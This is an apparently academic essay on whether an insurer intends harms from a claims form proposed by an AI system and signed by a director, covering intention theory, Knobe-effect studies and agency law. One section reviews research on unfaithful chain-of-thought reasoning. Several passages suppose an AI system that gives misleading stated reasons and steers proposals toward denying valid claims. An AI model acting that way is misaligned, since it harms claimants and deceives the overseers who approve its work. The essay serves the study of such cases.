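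The insurer now behaves as it would if the director in B were running the form. It keeps track of the dropouts, and when one way of producing them fails, it tries another. Bratman treats these as signs of an intention, and they appear in the company's own conduct month after month. The director in A may still care only about the files, but would be wrong to say that this is all the company aims at. By signing, the director gave control of the form to a system that aims to produce dropouts, but did not thereby come to share that aim.

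### Approving the form without the reasoning

The second answer is more plausible in the original case, where the system makes one proposal and has no further role. An appeals court can uphold a judgment while rejecting the lower court's reasons, and the judgment then rests on the appeals court's reasons. Similarly, the director in A can approve the form for their own reasons, and the insurer need not adopt the system's reason for proposing it. In B, the director accepts the system's reason. In C, the director has read no reasons and so cannot have approved any.

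Unlike appeals courts, however, directors often sign without writing down their grounds. If the director in A records nothing, the only reasoning in the file is the system's. Suppose a new manager has to decide next year whether to pay for a helpline. The manager looks up what the form is for, finds 4 million attributed to people giving up, and turns the helpline down. The company is then acting on the system's reason, although the director never accepted it. To prevent this, the director has to record the other grounds, and would be wise to take the 4 million out of the budget as well.

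The director's grounds may also not explain every part of the form. Suppose it has 40 questions, and 20 would have made the files just as clean. List notes that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. In A, the insurer introduced a form rather than no form because the director wanted cleaner files. But that doesn't explain why the form has 40 questions rather than 20. The only explanation is that longer forms make more people give up, and the system was looking for savings.

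On the second answer, the insurer has no reason of its own for the other 20 questions, so it isn't aiming at anything by asking them. This would be hard to explain to a claimant who gave up at question 31. The director may never have wondered whether the form could be shorter. That is careless, but it doesn't mean the director wanted a long form. If someone showed the director the shorter version and the director kept the long one, it would be much harder to believe that the files were the only reason.

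### When the stated reason is not the real one

The director can't approve the system's reasoning without seeing it. The director sees only a written explanation, which may not describe what produced the proposal.

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether this text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they added misleading cues to the prompts, such as a pattern in where the marked answers appeared in the worked examples. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

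These tests show that a model can leave a decisive factor out of its written reasoning, not that it usually does. Researchers planted the hints, and a model can follow a hint without any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the task right. *Lie to Me* reports that one comparison found reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, substantially more faithful than other models. That comparison tried only one type of hint, though. But models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

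If this carries over to the claims system, the arithmetic in its written reasoning may be fairly reliable, because it has to add up costs and savings somewhere. Its account of why it picked this form over the others deserves less trust. The director may not see any of this reasoning, and probably gets only a memo that the system wrote afterward. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) deals with the gap between what a model writes while thinking and what it tells the user.

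The insurer can check whether the system's stated reasoning explains its decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The insurer can run this test many times because the system, unlike a director, can repeat the decision with different figures.

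Suppose the memo gives cleaner files as the reason for recommending the form. The insurer first runs the system again with a forecast in which the files get no cleaner. The form still saves 4 million and costs 2 million, so a system that aims for savings still recommends it. The insurer then restores the cleaner files and takes out the dropouts. The form now saves 1 million and costs 2 million, so the system no longer recommends it. The recommendation therefore depended on the dropouts, and the reason in the memo was wrong.

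A director in A who believed the memo has approved both the form and the memo's reasoning. If the insurer gets its purpose from the reasoning the director approved, then it introduced the form for the sake of its files, even though the files had almost nothing to do with why the system proposed it. Similarly, a minister can adopt the argument of a speech without asking whether the speechwriter believed it. The insurer still has a purpose when the explanation is unfaithful, but it doesn't acquire the system's real reason through the director's signature, because nobody can approve reasoning they have never seen.

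The system's real reason still affects which proposals the director receives. Over a year, the system might propose ten changes, such as a new form, a shorter deadline and a stricter rule about signatures, each with a respectable explanation and each likely to discourage claimants. The director could approve all ten for the reasons in the memos, and the insurer would then have a claims procedure that looks designed to avoid paying. Comparing the results of the ten changes might reveal this, though reading each memo carefully would not.

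### If the aim is nobody's

On Keshet's view, the AI system had no aim to pass on. The director in A approved a form with a known side effect, and responsibility lies with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system. This view avoids having to explain how a company could acquire a machine's aim through a person who doesn't share it. But it may also look convenient for the insurer, and List warns against letting companies escape liability because "the algorithm did it".

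But if the system has no aims, the aims of the people around it matter more. List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does by operating, authorizing or designing it, and Popa would have us look at the goals they gave it. The analysts asked for savings in claims handling and did not rule out savings from leaving valid claims unpaid. Most of a claims department's spending goes to claimants, so the analysts should have expected some proposals to cut those payments.

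That is a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the analysts intended the dropouts. Someone who asks a travel agent for the cheapest route to Rome doesn't intend to spend a night on a bench in Milan. If the agent offers that route and the traveller books it, the traveller has at least knowingly accepted the night on the bench.

For a single signature, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the system has aims of its own. The insurer can't acquire aims the system lacks, and it doesn't acquire the system's actual aims when the director signs for other reasons. The system's aims, or whatever it has in place of them, matter much more when it keeps adjusting the form or chooses which proposals the director sees.

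### Humans in the right places

Whether the insurer is to blame for the dropouts is a further question. Storrs-Fox begins with a dog that dirties the carpet. The owner may be annoyed, but few people think the dog is guilty, because dogs don't understand morality. Many philosophers say the same of current AI systems. A company made up of people does understand morality, through its members. Boeing's employees, for instance, could recognize that "we" have cut too many corners, and the company could respond by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.

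Companies are becoming what Storrs-Fox calls mixed groups, with AI agents in some of the roles that people used to fill. They keep their moral grasp as long as some people remain. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for an act only if it could have applied its moral grasp to that act, and that a mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in producing the act. Suppose the insurer has an excellent ethics committee, but its systems design and launch the form overnight with no person involved. By this standard, the insurer may not be culpable for the form.

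Storrs-Fox doubts that the human members always form a group of their own that we can blame. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, don't form an agent, since they have no goals as left-handers and do nothing together except as part of the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't turn the left-handed ones into an agent.

Storrs-Fox's 2024 essay doesn't specify which roles humans must fill, and Storrs-Fox lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review. A director who reads the forecast and is free to refuse seems to fill such a role as well as anyone could. The insurer could have asked, through that director, whether it should profit from not paying its debts. The condition is only that the group *could* bring its grasp to bear, so it doesn't help the insurer that the directors in A and B signed anyway.

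We can't tell much from the fact that a director has never refused a proposal, because every proposal might have been acceptable. A better test is whether the director would have refused a much worse one, such as a proposal forecast to leave 50 claimants to die for lack of treatment. If the director reads the files and would have refused it, the insurer's conscience can affect its decisions, even if it has never yet changed one. This isn't true of a director who signs without reading, who would have approved that proposal too.

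Even so, the director in C could have opened the file, and people don't lose an ability by not using it. The ability doesn't have to be perfect either, but it can become very small. If reviewers notice hardly anything after their fiftieth approval of the day, the insurer probably could not apply any moral understanding to the sixtieth.

This has the awkward consequence that an insurer that gives its director sixty proposals a day might be less culpable for the form than one that gives its director three. Storrs-Fox can reply that the insurer is culpable for the workload, which people chose and could have considered morally. That is true, but a claimant might reasonably want the company to answer for the lost money as well as its staffing. Storrs-Fox advises preventing such cases by putting humans in the right places and, as far as possible, letting AI agents act only as members of groups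 with humans in those places.

List is less sure that the moral understanding has to come from humans. For List, we must be able to challenge an organization with moral reasons and it must respond to them, however it manages this internally. An AI reviewer that noticed the insurer owed the claimants their money and sent the form back could, in principle, be part of how the insurer responds to moral reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, disagree, arguing that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack the necessary autonomy because of its history. They also argue against the idea that groups of humans and robots can be morally responsible.

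Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about robots, an AI reviewer could make it easier to blame the insurer. Suppose the reviewer attached a note to the forecast objecting that the 4 million belonged to the claimants, and the director read the note and signed. The insurer could hardly claim afterward that its moral understanding had played no part in the decision, because someone with the authority to refuse had read the objection.

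## How people judge an executive who approves a side effect

A director who reads an objection and signs anyway is in much the same position as the chairman in a short story that researchers have been showing to members of the public for more than twenty years. In the story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, only about profit, and tells the vice-president to go ahead. The program harms the environment. The researchers then ask whether the chairman harmed it intentionally.

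In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a story about a company chairman who approves a program to increase profits. He knows the program will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and in both he says he doesn't care about that effect. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 other people with a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill, either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. Researchers now call this asymmetry the Knobe effect.

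Like the director in A, the chairman approves somebody else's plan to get one result while foreseeing another. But the damage to the environment adds nothing to the chairman's profits, whereas the lost claims pay for the insurer's form. If most people think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they would probably think the same of the director in A and the lost claims.

### "Intentionally" and "his intention"

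Most people don't think the chairman intended the harm. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe gave the same stories to 63 people. He asked some whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and others whether it was his intention to harm or help it.

| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| He did it intentionally | 87% | 20% |
| It was his intention | 29% | 0% |

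Only about 15 people answered each question, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 87% and 29% is too large to attribute to chance. Most people seem to accept that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it, which Bratman argued on other grounds. They would probably say that the director in A drove claimants away intentionally, but that this was not the director's intention. For B, most people would probably say yes to both.

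### A conversation, not just a decision

Knobe introduces the experiment with an abstract summary in which the chairman believes that the program will make money and also have some effect *x*. He doesn't care about *x* and goes ahead only for the money. The two versions in the summary differ only in what *x* is, but the stories people read differ in other ways too.

In the harm version, the vice-president says that the program will raise profits *but* will also harm the environment. This is an objection, or at least a warning, and the chairman dismisses it. In the help version, the vice-president says that the program will raise profits *and* help the environment. These are two benefits, and the chairman answers that only one of them matters to him. People asked whether he helped intentionally have just read him say that helping was not the point, so they may take the question to be about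 his aim. People who read the harm version may instead take it to be about his choice to go ahead anyway.

The claims director in A receives only a forecast, with no one to explain it. The forecast lists the 4 million under savings, whereas the vice-president would have introduced it with "but". The director can therefore sign without dismissing a warning. If people are reacting to the chairman's dismissal of a warning, they may be more lenient with the director. That would be unfortunate, because an insurer could then protect its executives by having its AI system present every harm as a benefit.

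### Why the answers differ

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two stories, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might explain why people called one side effect intentional more often than the other. If so, people judge an act morally as part of deciding whether it was intentional, not only afterward.

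Knobe later refined this idea, as Cova explains in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*. People compare the agent's attitude with the attitude they think he ought to have. They think an executive ought to be reluctant to harm the environment and keen to help it, so an indifferent executive seems too willing to harm it and not willing enough to help it.

A less surprising explanation is that people suspect the chairman in the harm version of wanting the harm. Cova describes a test of this by Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, who rewrote the help version so that the chairman was delighted to help. People now thought he wanted to help about as much as the original chairman wanted to harm. Even so, 56% said he helped intentionally, while 87% said the original chairman harmed intentionally. So what people think the chairman wants may explain some of the difference, but not all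 of it.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that the answers reflect how people use the word "intentionally" in conversation more than their concept of intentional action. Saying "He didn't do it intentionally" usually suggests that he is not to blame. People who blame the chairman may therefore say "intentionally" just to avoid excusing him.

Knobe answered with a test that avoids the word "intentionally". He had 77 people rate how natural it sounds to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". We normally explain only intentional actions in this way. On a scale from −3 to +3, the sentence about harming averaged +0.6, which is only slightly natural, and the one about helping averaged −1. Calling a sentence odd doesn't excuse anyone, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that people were expressing blame.

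If Adams and Steadman are right, the effect should disappear once people can condemn the chairman in some other way. Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, reported that it does. Their participants tended to agree with a statement that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and that he was morally responsible and deserved blame. They agreed about as much as other participants did with a statement that the chairman in the help version did not help the environment intentionally.

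Someone might agree with the whole statement because of its second half. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler separated the parts in three studies and concluded that the effect survives. In one, 67 people ranked four statements. About half gave first place to the statement that the chairman acted intentionally and was to blame, and about a fifth to the statement that he was to blame but did not act intentionally. In another, 54 people rated whether he was responsible and to blame before rating whether he acted intentionally. They had already condemned him, so they did not need the word "intentionally" to do so, but they still tended to agree that he harmed the environment intentionally. None agreed that he was to blame but denied that he acted intentionally.

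In the remaining study, which had 250 participants, 50 people rated all four statements side by side. Half of these agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not. Sytsma and colleagues do not settle on an explanation, but they take seriously the possibility that "intentionally" has a wide sense, which covers whatever we knowingly do and deserve blame for, and a narrow sense, which covers only what we want or choose as a means. That would fit Knobe's finding about "intention", which people seem to take in the narrow sense. If so, someone who says the director in A acted intentionally, and a minute later says the opposite, need not have changed their mind about anything the director did.

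Holton (2010), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, attributes the asymmetry to norms. As Cova summarizes the argument, people violate a norm intentionally if they know they are violating it, but they conform to a norm intentionally only if it guides them. For example, a driver who knows she is doing 50 in a 30 zone intentionally breaks the speed limit, even if she only wants to get home. A driver doing 20 because of a traffic jam is not intentionally keeping to the limit.

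Insurers ought to pay what they owe, and the director in A knowingly approves a procedure that will stop this insurer from doing so. On Holton's account, the director therefore breaks the norm intentionally. Suppose instead that the form had made claiming easier and the director had approved it only for the sake of the files. The insurer would then have paid more of what it owed, but the director would not have brought that about intentionally.

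But it is unclear whose norms count. In a story that Cova discusses, a terrorist learns that his son is in a nightclub where someone has planted a bomb. He thinks it is wrong to save the Americans who are also there, but he defuses the bomb because he can't save his son otherwise. He knowingly breaks his own norm, yet only 23% of people say that he saved the Americans intentionally. Perhaps people apply their own norms rather than his, or perhaps his reluctance matters. The philosopher Frank Hindriks proposes that a side effect is intentional if the agent sees it as a reason against acting and goes ahead without caring. The terrorist does care about that reason, so he doesn't meet the condition.

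Hindriks's proposal would count a harm as intentional if the director was indifferent to it, and might excuse a director who regretted it. This seems closer to how people react than the reverse. But Cova ran two further studies and concluded that the proposal fails as it stands.

The asymmetry itself is fairly secure. Holton notes that researchers have found it in several languages and in children as young as four. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, replicated and extended twelve studies of how norm violations affect judgments that seem unrelated to norms. People also tend to think that someone who breaks a norm acted more freely, did more to cause what followed, and is less happy.

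### Boards and companies

The chairman is one person, unlike the insurer. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced him with groups. Participants rated from 0 to 8 how much they agreed that the group had intentionally harmed or helped the environment, and ratings of 5 or more counted as agreement.

| Who made the decision | People | Harmed intentionally | Helped intentionally |
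|---|---|---|---|
| A board that says it doesn't care | 65 | 97% | 21% |
| A board whose members all opposed the program | 102 | 76% | 23% |
| A board whose chairman announces the decision | 103 | 78% | 31% |
| ACME Inc., with no individuals mentioned | 206 | 87% | 44% |

In the second story, every board member opposed the program and tried to prevent it, but "the interests of the company and the shareholders prevailed". Three-quarters of the people who read the harm version still said the board had harmed the environment intentionally. If they had judged the board only by adding up their judgments of its members, one would expect a much lower figure.

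To address the objection that the members must have voted for the program whatever they privately wanted, Michael and Szigeti gave another 411 people a story with three named board members and a decision-making protocol that left no room for the members' personal views. Half read that the members opposed the program, and half that they supported it. Participants rated the members as acting less intentionally when they opposed the program (5.1, compared with 6.0 when they supported it). The board's rating fell less, from 6.0 to 5.6, and the members' views made no difference to how much blame or praise the board got. People evidently hold the board responsible separately from its members.

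However, participants rated the members above the midpoint for intentionally bringing about the program's effects, even though the members had tried to stop it and had no power to do so. It is hard to think of any sense in which they brought about those effects intentionally. Some participants may have assumed that the members could have resigned, or may have rated them based on disapproval of the board as a whole. Either way, the ratings are doubtful evidence about anyone's state of mind.

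The ACME story is the closest to the case of an insurer that relies on an AI system. Data suggest that a program will increase profits and harm the environment, and the company goes ahead in line with its policies. This is roughly variant C without the director. Among people who read this version, 87% thought ACME harmed the environment intentionally and 91% thought it deserved blame. French would have agreed with them, since he looked for a company's reasons in its policies. But some participants may have pictured executives reading the data, which doesn't happen in variant C.

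These experiments also help show whether people were reacting to the chairman's rude reply. Only the first board makes a speech about not caring. For harm, the average rating was 7.5 with the speech and 6.9 for the board whose members all objected, so the speech seems to matter little. For help, it was 1.3 with the speech and 3.8 without it. Apparently, people feel sure that the help was unintentional mainly when the board has said it doesn't care. The stories differ in other ways, and they all keep the "but", so this is only a hint that signing in silence would not do much to protect the claims director.

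Michael and Szigeti describe their results as evidence that people attribute *intentions* to groups. But their study asked participants whether the group acted *intentionally*, and Knobe had already found that most people who say the chairman acted intentionally would not say that the harm was his intention. If people judge ACME as they judge the chairman, most of them would deny that it intended the harm, but no study seems to have asked them.

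### When one member of the team is an AI system

Researchers studying AI have usually asked who is responsible, and how they ask matters a great deal. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loans at a bank, made up of a human and either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal audit finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

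Participants blamed the human more when the other team member was an AI system. In the first study, people imagined being on the team and assigned themselves 48 points of blame when paired with AI and 41 when paired with a colleague. In the other three studies, the human's share was between 55 and 66 with an AI system and between 45 and 56 with a colleague. Participants showed this pattern whether the mistake was serious or a filing error, and whether they were judging themselves or someone else.

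Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI system as less free to choose. In the study that tested this explanation, the difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. This is suggestive, but participants rated both autonomy and responsibility in the same questionnaire, so their judgments of responsibility may have influenced their judgments of autonomy. The extent to which people thought the system had a mind did not explain the effect.

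On the slider, every point taken off the machine goes to the human. A share of 65 might mean that people blame this employee more than they would if the employee had worked with a colleague, or that they blame the employee as much but are less willing to blame software. Participants also couldn't use the slider to blame the bank, which chose the system, or the company that built it. The studies don't bear directly on intention, because the stories are about mistakes and no one on the team approves a result they foresee.

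*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, avoids the problem with the slider. Its two experiments used a story in which an AI system at a hospital wrongly classifies a patient as low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who works with it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. The nurse had to authorize each decision ("in the loop"), could step in when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no part once the system was running ("out of the loop"). The system got about the same rating in all three cases. The ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed little between "in the loop" and "on the loop". All three changed when the nurse was out of the loop, and the nurse's changed by far the most. People seem to care whether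 someone could have stopped the decision, but not much about whether the procedure required that person's approval.

If that carries over to the insurer, people would judge a director who has to approve each form much like one who has ten days to veto it. The finding may not show whether people distinguish accepting a plan from failing to object to it. The same death followed whether the nurse approved or stayed silent, and participants had to say who was responsible for it, not who had endorsed the decision.

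The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had designed the arrangement. In the good version, the system responded to the reasons the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person understood what it could do and what its effects were likely to be. When the design failed to meet these conditions, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible. The public may therefore have little sympathy for a claims director with sixty proposals to approve in a day, even if it also blames whoever set the workload.

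### Can a survey show that someone intended a result?

The chairman's state of mind is the same in both of Knobe's stories, at least as Knobe describes it. He expects an effect, doesn't care about it, and acts for profit. If an intention is a state of mind, he either intends the effect in both stories or in neither. Most people answer "Did he do it intentionally?" differently for the two stories, so their answers can't depend only on his intention.

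The question about the chairman's intention is better suited to the purpose. Most participants said that he didn't intend the harm, which agrees with most of the philosophical accounts. But 29% said that he did, while nobody said that he intended to help, so some people's answers to this question may also depend on morals, though it is hard to be sure with so few participants.

A more basic limit is that the researchers tell participants what the chairman knows and wants, so the surveys measure how people apply a word once those facts are settled. In a real company, people argue about those facts. If the director in A says "I only wanted cleaner files", a survey can't show whether that is true. Finding out would require knowing what the director did when somebody proposed a helpline. Researchers could test how well people use such evidence to distinguish directors like those in A and B, but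 none of these experiments did.

Surveys are more relevant to what an accusation means. If a claimant writes to the insurer, "You did this intentionally", most readers will probably take it to mean that the company knew what the form would do and is to blame for going ahead. The company can't answer that charge by showing that the lost claims were a side effect.

Michael and Szigeti accept that ordinary people may be wrong about groups, but they think that any philosopher who denies that groups can act has to explain why people talk as if they could. This seems fair, but people may just be speaking figuratively, as they do when they say that a car refuses to start. They may mean what they say about ACME more literally, since 91% of them blamed it. Researchers could test this by asking whether ACME intended the harm, and then whether the answer changes when an AI system recommended the program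 and a director signed it without reading it.

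## How the law treats approval as intent

Claimants who only want the money their insurer owes them under their policies don't have to prove what anyone intended. A company also generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whatever its management wanted. Intent matters when someone seeks more, such as a criminal conviction or punitive damages. A court then needs a rule for inferring intent from a signed approval.

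The law has several tests for when approval counts as intent. Some depend on what the signatory knew, and others on why they signed or how senior they were. Many come from areas of law far from insurance, such as murder and the rights of city employees, and would never apply directly to the claims form. They are still worth comparing because the judges and legislators who made them had to say exactly what approval amounts to.

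### Approving an act that has already happened

In variant D, the form came into use in January and the director approved it at the end of March. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American Law Institute summary of case law, the company can then count as having authorized the form since January.

Section 4.06 adds that a ratification does not bind people who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize they lacked that knowledge. In D, those facts would surely include that claimants were already giving up. A director who has read the forecast and seen the first three months' figures knows enough to be bound.

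Suppose instead that the director signs in March without reading anything, which combines D with C. This director lacks the full knowledge that the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction requires. But section 4.06 of the Restatement protects only people who are unaware that they are missing something. This director knows they haven't read the file, and has arguably accepted the risk of whatever is in it. The insurer's lawyers would therefore prefer the jury instruction, while the claimants' lawyers would prefer the Restatement.

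A company can ratify an unauthorized act without signing anything if it accepts the benefits while knowing the material facts, according to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026). If senior managers learned in February where the extra money was coming from and kept it, the insurer may have ratified the form before the director signed it.

All this concerns authority rather than aims, so it leaves open why the insurer had the form in January.

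### Can a company ratify what an AI system did?

Ratification also requires that somebody performed the act. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a marketing company sent an unlawful text message and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court held that a company can't ratify the act of someone who neither was its agent nor claimed to be one.

This is no obstacle if an operations manager told the staff to start using the form in January, expecting the director's approval to be a formality, because the manager is an employee who acted for the insurer. But suppose the AI system runs the claims website and put the form online itself. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. *AI Agents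 and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to anyone's control. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) adds that an AI agent is neither a human nor a legal person such as a corporation. On a strict reading, then, the insurer has no person's act to ratify.

Some lawyers expect ratification to apply anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists it among the rules that will matter for AI agents, and LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* considers it as a remedy under Indian contract law. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) also draws on agency law. A 2025 draft of the paper starts from the rule that a principal is liable for wrongs it authorized or ratified, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, limited to foreseeable harms. That would be a new rule modelled on ratification, which seems more honest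 than pretending the software consented to something.

The strict reading also helps the insurer less than one might expect. If the system isn't an agent, it is equipment that the insurer operates, like its phone lines, and whatever the system puts on the website is the insurer's own act from the start. The insurer then has nothing to ratify, and the signature in March adds nothing to its responsibility for what happened in January. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that reaches a similar conclusion about civil liability and explains why a system's autonomy should not, by itself, create a gap in responsibility.

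If a court did treat the system as an agent, the system might already have had authority in January. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal who gives an agent wide discretion must accept the agent's reasonable acts, even if the principal later regrets granting it. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that authority might also arise by implication when a user repeatedly lets a system perform a type of task without intervening. A director who has signed every proposal for two years may have given the system implied authority without deciding to.

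### Approving a decision and its basis

A dispute over a city architect's job produced a rule that separates approving a decision from approving the reasons for it. In 1980, James Praprotnik, who worked for St. Louis, successfully appealed a 15-day suspension. Two years later his superiors transferred him to clerical work at another agency, and at the end of 1983 the city laid him off. He sued, arguing that officials were punishing him for the appeal. The jury cleared the three individual defendants but found the city liable.

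Section 1983, a federal statute on violations of constitutional and other federal rights, makes cities answer for their own policies but not automatically for what their employees do. In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), a case brought under that statute, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, said that one way a subordinate's decision can become the city's is for officials with final authority to "approve a subordinate's decision and the basis for it". Simply going along with the decision is not enough, because officials may be assuming that their subordinates are following the city's policies. Nor is failing to look into its basis, especially if the wrong lies in a "retaliatory motive or other unstated rationale".

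Courts still use this rule. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Section 1983 Claim Against Local Governing Body Defendants Based on Ratification*, the plaintiff must prove approval of both the decision and the basis for it. The instruction cites a case that requires the policymaker to know of the violation and actually approve of it.

A private insurer's claims form would not normally come under section 1983, but the distinction fits the directors well. The director in B approves both the form and the reason the system gave for it. The director in A approves the form but would say the reason was their own. That is harder to believe if they recorded no reservations when they signed a forecast that openly lists the 4 million. The director in C failed to look into the basis for the form, so the decision to use it is the company's, but the reasoning behind it is not.

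Justice O'Connor also said that it would be different if a subordinate's decision was "cast in the form of a policy statement" and the policymaker expressly approved it. The claims form applies to everyone, so it is closer to a policy statement than one employee's transfer is. Even in C, then, the insurer could hardly deny that requiring the form is its policy.

How much this matters depends on what is wrong with the form. An employer may lawfully transfer an architect unless it does so for a forbidden reason, so Praprotnik's case depended entirely on motive. If it is wrong to use a form that will stop 2,000 people from getting their money, whatever the insurer's reasons, a claimant needn't show that anyone approved the system's reasoning.

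The rule about unstated reasons would cause problems when an AI system's written explanation isn't the real one. A director who approves that explanation has not approved the real basis for the decision, so the rule would make an organization safer the less its system disclosed. A partial safeguard is that a series of decisions can amount to a custom that a supervisor must have known about. If the system makes ten proposals in a year and they all discourage claimants, the director would find it hard to deny knowing about the pattern.

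Justice Brennan agreed that the city should win on the transfer but thought the plurality's approach unrealistic. He wanted the jury to determine who actually makes policy, rather than relying only on state and local law. Justice O'Connor replied that cities can't predict how juries will assess their "actual power structures". At an insurer whose director signs everything, a jury following Justice Brennan's approach might conclude that the AI system makes claims policy. It is hard to see what a court could do with that conclusion, since the system holds no office and no rules give it authority to make policy.

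### Punitive damages in California

California's rule on punitive damages could reach a real claims director more easily. Under section 3294(b) of the state's Civil Code, quoted in the National Law Review, an employer owes these damages for an employee's conduct only if it authorized or ratified the conduct, knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others, or was itself guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. If the employer is a corporation, the authorization, ratification, knowledge or malice must be that of an officer, director or managing agent.

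"Director" here means a member of the board, so a claims director may have to count as a managing agent instead. The California Supreme Court took up *White v. Ultramar* (1999) because lower courts disagreed about who counts as a managing agent. According to a 2021 decision excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the test from *White* is whether the employee exercised "substantial discretionary authority over significant aspects of a corporation's business". Someone who sets the procedure for a whole class of claims probably meets that test.

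Horvitz & Levy's *Major v. Western Home* (2009) reports that a California appeals court upheld an award of $646,471.53 in these damages against an insurer that had hired an outside administrator to process claims. Giving the work to another company did not protect the insurer. An insurer that gave the work to software could argue differently, because the statute is about the acts of employees. But a claimant could point to the manager who approved the software's proposal.

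Unlike the rule in *Praprotnik*, the California statute doesn't mention the basis of a decision. The approver has to know about the wrongful conduct but need not share the motive behind it. Horvitz & Levy describe a case in which a managing agent named Boland made the final decision to dismiss an employee on his subordinates' recommendation. The appeals court found no evidence that Boland knew of any malicious or oppressive conduct by them, so his approval did not ratify it. The director in C is in a similar position, except that the director had the evidence on the desk.

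For A and B, much depends on what counts as malice, and an intent to injure is enough. Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* quotes a court decision that requires a plaintiff who can't show such intent to show both "despicable conduct" and a willful and conscious disregard of their interests. The director in A knowingly disregards the claimants' interests, so a jury would have to decide whether approving the form was despicable. It could therefore treat A the same as B, based on a moral judgment of the director's conduct rather than a finding about the director's aims.

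An employer does not ratify misconduct merely by failing to punish it. Horvitz & Levy's *Employer's failure to terminate alleged harasser is not sufficient evidence of ratification* (2025) discusses *Montes v. SPS Technologies*, in which a former employee sought punitive damages from a company that had not dismissed the supervisor he accused of harassment. The court rejected that claim. The director in D does more than fail to punish someone, because signing keeps the harmful procedure going.

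### When the adviser has the bad motive

What the approver knew matters under the rules so far. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the person who made the decision had no bad motive and did not know that anyone else had one.

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and a member of the US Army Reserve. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his military duties and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to him, did not exist. Her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, later reported that Staub had violated the warning. Linda Buck, the vice-president for human resources, relied on that report, reviewed Staub's file and fired him. Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to reservists. A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a statute that bars employers from firing people because of their military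 service.

The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or similar penalty, and proximately causes one. Buck's independent judgment did not stop the supervisor's act from being a proximate cause, because a harm can have more than one. The hospital argued that only the motive of the person who really made the decision should count. The Court objected that an employer could then protect itself by keeping the official who fires people away from the supervisors and having that official read the file before each dismissal. An investigation does not automatically protect the employer either, because the investigator may rely on facts the biased supervisor supplied.

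The Court avoided basing the employer's liability on one person's malice combined with another person's act. It noted that the older Restatement of Agency suggests courts generally can't combine the two, and that other courts disagree about this. Instead, it attributed both the motive and the responsibility for the dismissal to the same supervisor.

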